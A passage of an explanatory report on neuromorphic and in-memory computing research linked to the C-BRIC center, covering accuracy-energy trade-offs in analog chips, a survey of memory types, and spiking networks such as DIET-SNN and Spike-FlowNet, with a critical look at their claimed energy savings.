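Designers can make a digital chip as precise as they like by adding bits. An analog array has noise, and its designers can often save energy by accepting more of it, so an efficiency figure for an analog chip means little without the chip's accuracy. In work also done at Illinois with C-BRIC's support, Gonugondla, Sakr and colleagues mathematically analyzed the limits of this trade-off in *Fundamental Limits on Energy-Delay-Accuracy of In-memory Architectures in Inference Applications* (2020).

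Shanbhag and Roy found that papers almost never reported how noisy the arithmetic was. Many gave the accuracy of a network instead, but not the number of examples they had tested on the chip. A team could run its chip at a noisy, low-energy setting and still get a good score by picking easy pictures. To be within 1 percentage point of the true accuracy with 95% confidence, they calculated, a team needs at least 50,000 randomly chosen examples:

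*M > 1 / [4(1 − 0.95) × 0.01²] = 50,000*

This formula is very cautious because it assumes almost nothing about how the errors are distributed. The usual statistical approximation gives at most about 9,600 images, which is still a lot to run through a laboratory prototype.

### Choosing a memory

Kaushik Roy returned to the subject in December 2025 with colleagues from Purdue and Georgia Tech. Roy, Kosta and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the memory wall*, surveyed in-memory computing by type of memory. C-BRIC had ended by then, and its successor CoCoSys funded all of them. They found a use for each type and a serious drawback in most:

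- SRAM is fast, and digital versions such as IMPULSE are exact. Analog versions can be more efficient, but their output converters use up to 60% of the energy and nearly 80% of the area. Some researchers have cut each column's output to one bit, or slightly more, to get rid of the converters.
- DRAM, a computer's main memory, is where large models already sit. Adding two 8-bit numbers inside it takes 33 steps in one Purdue design, but every column can do an addition at the same time.
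- Non-volatile memories such as memristors keep their contents without power. Complete in-memory systems built with them stored 0.49 to 1.31 megabits per square millimeter, against 1.92 and 2.80 for two digital systems that used the same kind of memory only for storage.
- Flash memory is dense, and it suits spiking networks because one-bit spikes need no converters.

In their survey, Roy, Kosta and colleagues were cautious about memristors, which C-BRIC had made the basis of PUMA. They called computing in non-volatile memory "not a fully mature design concept" and considered the loss of accuracy a significant risk to its future. They were more hopeful about designing components to suit each other. One chip they described has 1.25 megabytes of memristor-type memory and the same amount of SRAM, and it keeps the memristor arrays switched off until a small spiking network detects something worth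 examining further.

Their main recommendation was to design algorithms and hardware together for a single platform that runs both spiking and ordinary neural networks. They suggested that an array like IMPULSE, C-BRIC's measured chip, could be the computing unit in a large accelerator organized like PUMA, which C-BRIC had simulated.

In *Why does artificial intelligence need active memory to succeed?*, an editorial published alongside the survey, R. Stanley Williams (2025) was enthusiastic about the field and thought speed and power could improve by a factor of a thousand or more. Williams spent 23 years at Hewlett-Packard and its successor, which helped to design PUMA, and is named on more than 230 patents, most of them from those years. Williams did not expect any single technology to be a complete solution, and warned that removing the memory bottleneck could "simply expose a new bottleneck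 somewhere else in the system".

The arithmetic is the same as for the camera. If moving data accounts for 90% of a computer's energy use and in-memory computing eliminates all of that energy use, the computer becomes 10 times as efficient, and further improvements to the memory cannot increase the gain. A similar limit already affected the larger chips that Shanbhag and Roy compared.

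## Experiments with spiking and brain-like networks

C-BRIC researchers also built spiking networks in software, mainly to learn how to train them. They measured accuracy directly by running the trained networks on standard image and camera-recording datasets. The energy figures are estimates because the networks did not run on spiking chips.

### A spiking unit, step by step

The usual model is the leaky integrate-and-fire unit, the "leaky" type that IMPULSE supports. Rathi and Roy (2020), in *DIET-SNN*, used this update rule:

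*u(t) = λ u(t−1) + Σⱼ wⱼ oⱼ(t) − v o(t−1)*

Here *u(t)* is the membrane potential at step *t*, and the leak factor *λ*, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old potential that the unit keeps. The middle term adds the weight *wⱼ* of every input that spikes, because *oⱼ(t)* is 1 for a spike and 0 otherwise. The last term subtracts the threshold *v* if the unit fired at the previous step. The unit fires whenever *u(t)* exceeds *v*.

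Suppose the threshold is 10, the leak factor is 0.9, and the unit has two inputs, A with weight 8 and B with weight 4:

| Step | Kept from before | Input | Reset | New potential | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 (A) | 0 | 8.0 | No |
| 2 | 7.2 | 0 | 0 | 7.2 | No |
| 3 | 6.5 | 4 (B) | 0 | 10.5 | Yes |
| 4 | 9.4 | 8 (A) | −10 | 7.4 | No |

B's spike is too weak on its own to make the unit fire. It succeeds at step 3 because the unit still holds most of what A sent two steps earlier. With a leak factor of 0.5, the potential at step 3 would be only 6 and the unit would not fire. The leak therefore determines how long earlier spikes affect the unit.

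### Training through a spike

Training normally adjusts a network's weights in small steps. For each weight, the computer calculates how much the error would change if the weight changed slightly. This slope, or gradient, shows which way to move the weight.

The calculation does not work with spikes. At step 3 in the table, raising B's weight from 4 to 4.1 would lift the potential to 10.6, but the unit would still send a single spike. The slope is zero, so it does not show whether to raise or lower the weight. Exactly at the threshold, the output jumps from 0 to 1 and the slope is undefined.

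One remedy is to train a conventional network and copy its weights into spiking units, whose spike rate represents a continuous value. A value of 0.37 becomes 37 spikes in 100 time steps, but in 5 steps the closest a unit can get is 2 spikes, or 0.4. Converted networks therefore tend to need many steps, from 62 to 2,500 in the earlier studies that Rathi and Roy compared.

The other remedy keeps the spikes but uses a smooth substitute for the slope during training, called a surrogate gradient. Rathi and Roy used

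*γ max(0, 1 − |u/v − 1|)*

where *γ* is a constant. The substitute is largest when the potential is at the threshold, and it falls to zero when the potential is either 0 or twice the threshold. At step 3 it is about 0.95*γ*, so training can now adjust B's weight. The drawback is the amount of computation, because the error signal has to go back through every time step as well as every layer. Training a spiking network could take several days even on high-performance graphics chips.

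### ReStoCNet and learning from spike timing

Srinivasan and Roy (2019), in *ReStoCNet*, did not use gradients to train the layers that pick out visual features. Their learning rule uses only the timing of spikes at the two ends of a connection, in line with the center's aim of learning from local information without labels. Each weight in these layers is either −1 or +1. If an input spikes just before the unit fires, it probably helped cause the firing, so the weight switches to +1 with a small probability. If the input spiked much earlier, the weight may switch to −1. For delays in between, the weight stays the same. Removing this middle range in a small test network lowered accuracy by more than 8 percentage points.

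ReStoCNet correctly classified 98.54% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST collection. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten categories, its accuracy was 66.23%, about 5 percentage points lower than that of an earlier spiking network with full-precision weights. The network processed each picture over 100 time steps of one simulated millisecond.

The timing rule contributed less than these scores suggest. On CIFAR-10, a version with one feature layer scored 64.31% after learning and 59.42% with random features. Much of the accuracy came from the final layers, which are conventional units that Srinivasan and Roy trained with gradients and labels. Three feature layers did no better than two.

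Srinivasan and Roy gave no energy estimate. They reported that ReStoCNet's features took up 39.5 times less memory for the digits and 21.7 times less for the photographs. But by a rough count, the digit network has only 324 feature weights and about 780,000 full-precision weights in its final layers, so shrinking the features alone hardly reduces the size of the whole network.

C-BRIC was one of several funders of ReStoCNet, alongside Intel, the National Science Foundation and the American and British militaries.

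### DIET-SNN and fewer time steps

DIET-SNN combines the two remedies. Rathi and Roy trained a conventional network, converted it to a spiking network, and then used a surrogate gradient to fine-tune the weights and each layer's threshold and leak factor. They fed pixel values directly into the first layer, whereas many earlier networks turned each pixel into a random train of spikes.

To separate the effects, they trained four versions of a 16-layer network called VGG16 to about 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last column shows how many times less energy each version would use than a conventional VGG16, by their estimate:

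| Version | Time steps | Spikes per unit | Energy advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random input spikes | 150 | 26 | 0.2 |
| Direct pixel values | 25 | 1.94 | 2.6 |
| With learned thresholds too | 15 | 1.47 | 3.4 |
| With learned leaks too | 5 | 0.39 | 12.4 |

Changing the input cut the number of steps by a factor of six, and learning the thresholds and leaks cut it by another factor of five. A threshold that is too high stops a unit from firing until many steps of input have built up, while one that is too low makes it fire at almost any input. Training finds a better compromise for each layer, and the leak removes leftover potential that would otherwise cause unnecessary spikes.

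The benefit also appears when the number of steps is fixed. On the much harder ImageNet photographs, conversion alone gave 24.58% accuracy at five steps. Retraining the weights raised it to 64.32%, and also learning the thresholds and leaks raised it to 69.00%. The conventional network scored 70.08%.

Rathi and Roy estimated an energy advantage of 6 to 18 times across all their networks. The 12.4-times advantage in the table depends on an average of 0.39 spikes per unit. Elsewhere they give an average of about 1.6 spikes per unit for VGG16, which would reduce the advantage to about 3 times. They credit C-BRIC, the National Science Foundation, Sandia National Laboratory and other defense funders.

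### Optical flow for drones

Event cameras are a more natural source of input for spiking networks than still photographs, in which nothing changes over time. Each pixel in an event camera sends a signal only when its brightness changes by a set amount, reporting the time and whether it became lighter or darker. In *Adaptive-SpikeNet*, Kosta and Roy (2022) put the power use of such a camera at about 10 milliwatts, compared with 3 watts for an ordinary one.

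Roy's group used event cameras to estimate optical flow, the speed and direction of each point's motion across the picture. A drone can use optical flow to judge how it is moving and avoid obstacles.

*Spike-FlowNet* (Lee, Kosta and colleagues, 2020), from Purdue and the University of Pennsylvania, used spiking units only in its first four layers. It did so because spikes tend to die out before they reach the end of a deep spiking network, and optical flow needs precise numbers. The spiking layers add up the camera's events over 5 or 20 time steps and pass the totals to conventional layers, which calculate the flow. When the team made some of the middle layers spiking too, the errors grew.

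The network learned without labels. The camera also took ordinary grayscale pictures, and the predicted flow was used to shift each picture back onto the one before it. Training reduced the mismatch between the shifted picture and the earlier one.

Their data came from MVSEC, a collection of event-camera recordings. They trained on one outdoor drive and tested on another drive and three indoor flights. The average error between consecutive pictures was 0.84 to 1.28 pixels on the flights, compared with 1.03 to 1.72 for EV-FlowNet, a similar conventional network. The two networks had the same error on the test drive. A conventional network trained by a different method beat both on all four test recordings.

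Lee and colleagues estimated that the spiking layers used 214 times less energy than conventional ones over 5 steps, and 25.5 times less over 20. The whole network used only about 17% less energy, which is close to the maximum possible, because the replaced layers account for 17.6% of the computation. Lee and colleagues suggested running the spiking layers on the device and the rest in the cloud. That would save the device's energy, but a drone that lost its connection could no longer estimate optical flow.

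### A fully spiking network

Adaptive-SpikeNet uses spikes throughout. To keep the spikes from dying out, Kosta and Roy let the network learn its thresholds and leaks, as in DIET-SNN. The later survey *Breaking the memory wall* reports that Adaptive-SpikeNet had about 20% lower error than a conventional network of the same size. A smaller version, with 0.27 million parameters instead of 13 million, could match the conventional network's performance using about a tenth of the energy.

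Kosta and Roy's own results show where these numbers come from. The errors below are totals for the four MVSEC test recordings, and the energies are estimates. The energy of the small conventional network follows from its published number of operations:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Total error (pixels) | Energy (millijoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EV-FlowNet, conventional | 13 | 4.77 | 24.5 |
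| Large spiking | 13 | 3.71 | 23.3 |
| Small conventional | 0.27 | 4.82 | 4.4 |
| Small spiking | 0.27 | 4.30 | 2.4 |

The survey's 20% seems to be the gap between the large spiking network and EV-FlowNet, which was four years old. The spiking network's error was 13% lower than that of a conventional network of the same size that Kosta and Roy trained themselves.

Most of the tenfold energy saving comes from making the network smaller. The small conventional network was nearly as accurate as EV-FlowNet and used less than a fifth of the energy. Switching to spikes cut energy use by a further factor of 1.84. Spikes also improved accuracy at every network size Kosta and Roy tested.

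The Spike-FlowNet paper credits C-BRIC, the National Science Foundation and others. Kosta and Roy named no funder, so Adaptive-SpikeNet's connection to the center is less certain, although Roy was running C-BRIC at the time. Neither paper reports a flight with the network on board. Both teams tested on recordings, so they could not observe what happens when a wrong estimate steers the drone.

Later designs combined spiking neurons with other components. *Best of Both Worlds* (2023) returned to a mixture of spiking and conventional layers, and reported 40% lower error and 22% less energy use than an all-spiking version. *ST-FlowNet* (2025) added recurrent modules, which give a network an explicit memory in addition to its membrane potentials.

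### Do spikes save energy?

The energy estimates for DIET-SNN, Spike-FlowNet and Adaptive-SpikeNet all assume that, on a chip made with an older 45-nanometer process, multiplying two 32-bit numbers and adding the result takes 4.6 picojoules, while an addition alone takes 0.9. A conventional network does one multiply-and-add for each connection, while a spiking network does one addition for each spike a connection carries. The spiking network therefore uses less energy as long as each connection carries fewer than about 5.1 spikes per inference.

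That test is easy to pass because a unit can fire at most once per time step, so a five-step network beats its conventional counterpart even if every unit fires at every step.

The ratio also depends on the type of number. *Enabling Spike-based Backpropagation for Training Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2019), an earlier Purdue paper, gives 3.2 and 0.1 picojoules for 32-bit integers, which would make the advantage far larger. But according to the same paper, memory traffic could use more energy than the arithmetic. Rathi and Roy likewise left data movement out of their estimate.

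*Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) includes the omitted memory traffic in the energy comparison. It also compares the spiking network with a conventional network of matching precision. Over five steps, a spiking unit can send zero to five spikes, which gives six possible values. A conventional unit can represent six values with 3 bits, so the fair comparison is with a 3-bit network, whose multiplications use much less energy than 32-bit ones. The conventional network also fetches each weight once, while the spiking network fetches it again for every spike.

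Yan and colleagues found that, under typical conditions for neuromorphic hardware, a five-step spiking network saves energy only if fewer than 5.7% of its units fire at each step. That limit works out to less than 0.3 spikes per connection per inference, while the simpler method gives a limit of 5.1.

Some of the Purdue networks are below this limit and others are above it. About 0.5% of the units in Spike-FlowNet's spiking layers fire at each step, which is well below the limit. DIET-SNN's smallest network is also below it, at about 3%, but its version of VGG16 is above it, at about 8% even with the lower of the two spike counts. In the small Adaptive-SpikeNet, about 56% of units fire at each step, nearly ten times the limit. The limit would change with different hardware, and Yan and colleagues derived it for units without a leak, but these differences are unlikely to account for a gap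 that wide.

Other researchers' estimates of the break-even point are 0.37, 1.72 and 4 spikes per connection, according to *Event-based optical flow on neuromorphic processor* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2025). The lowest figure comes from a study in which memory accounted for more than 95% of the energy.

Supporters of spiking networks can point to larger savings on specialized hardware. *A Comprehensive Review of Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) cites reductions of up to a thousand times, largely from skipping inactive units and unchanging input. Xu and colleagues defend spiking networks more carefully. They agreed that comparing additions with multiplications is "not convincing", and compared spiking and non-spiking networks on the same processor design, SENECA, which can skip zeros in either. They also trained both networks so that only about 5% of units were active.

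The task was again optical flow from an event camera. The spiking network used 75.2% of the conventional network's energy and 62.5% of its time, with slightly larger errors. The savings came mainly from its spikes being concentrated at fewer points in the picture, so that the processor had to read and write fewer membrane potentials, rather than from additions taking little energy. These figures come from a detailed simulation of the chip's circuits, which took about 30 hours to simulate 70 milliseconds of operation.

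A 25% energy saving is useful for a drone but far short of a tenfold reduction. The result also suggests that memory access is the right target for improvement. C-BRIC's IMPULSE chip addressed memory access by storing weights and membrane potentials in the same array, but the center's network papers include no estimates of how much energy their networks would use on the chip.

### A model of the visual cortex

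C-BRIC also wanted networks that make fewer dangerous mistakes. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness to Image Perturbations* (2020), by Dapello, Marques and colleagues, describes a relevant experiment from the MIT group of James DiCarlo, a C-BRIC investigator. The experiment's funders included SRC and DARPA.

The team replaced the first stage of ordinary image classifiers with a fixed model of the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. The model's filters respond to edges of particular sizes and angles and are matched to recordings from primates. The model also adds random noise like that of real neurons. The team then trained the remaining layers on ImageNet in the usual way.

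The combined networks resisted adversarial attacks much better. In these attacks, someone calculates tiny changes to a picture that make a network misclassify it. Much of this protection came from the noise. The networks handled everyday problems such as blur only slightly better, and they lost a few percentage points of accuracy on clean pictures. For a drone, the small gain on blur may matter more than the large gain against attacks, because it will encounter bad weather and shaky pictures more often than an adversary with access to its network.
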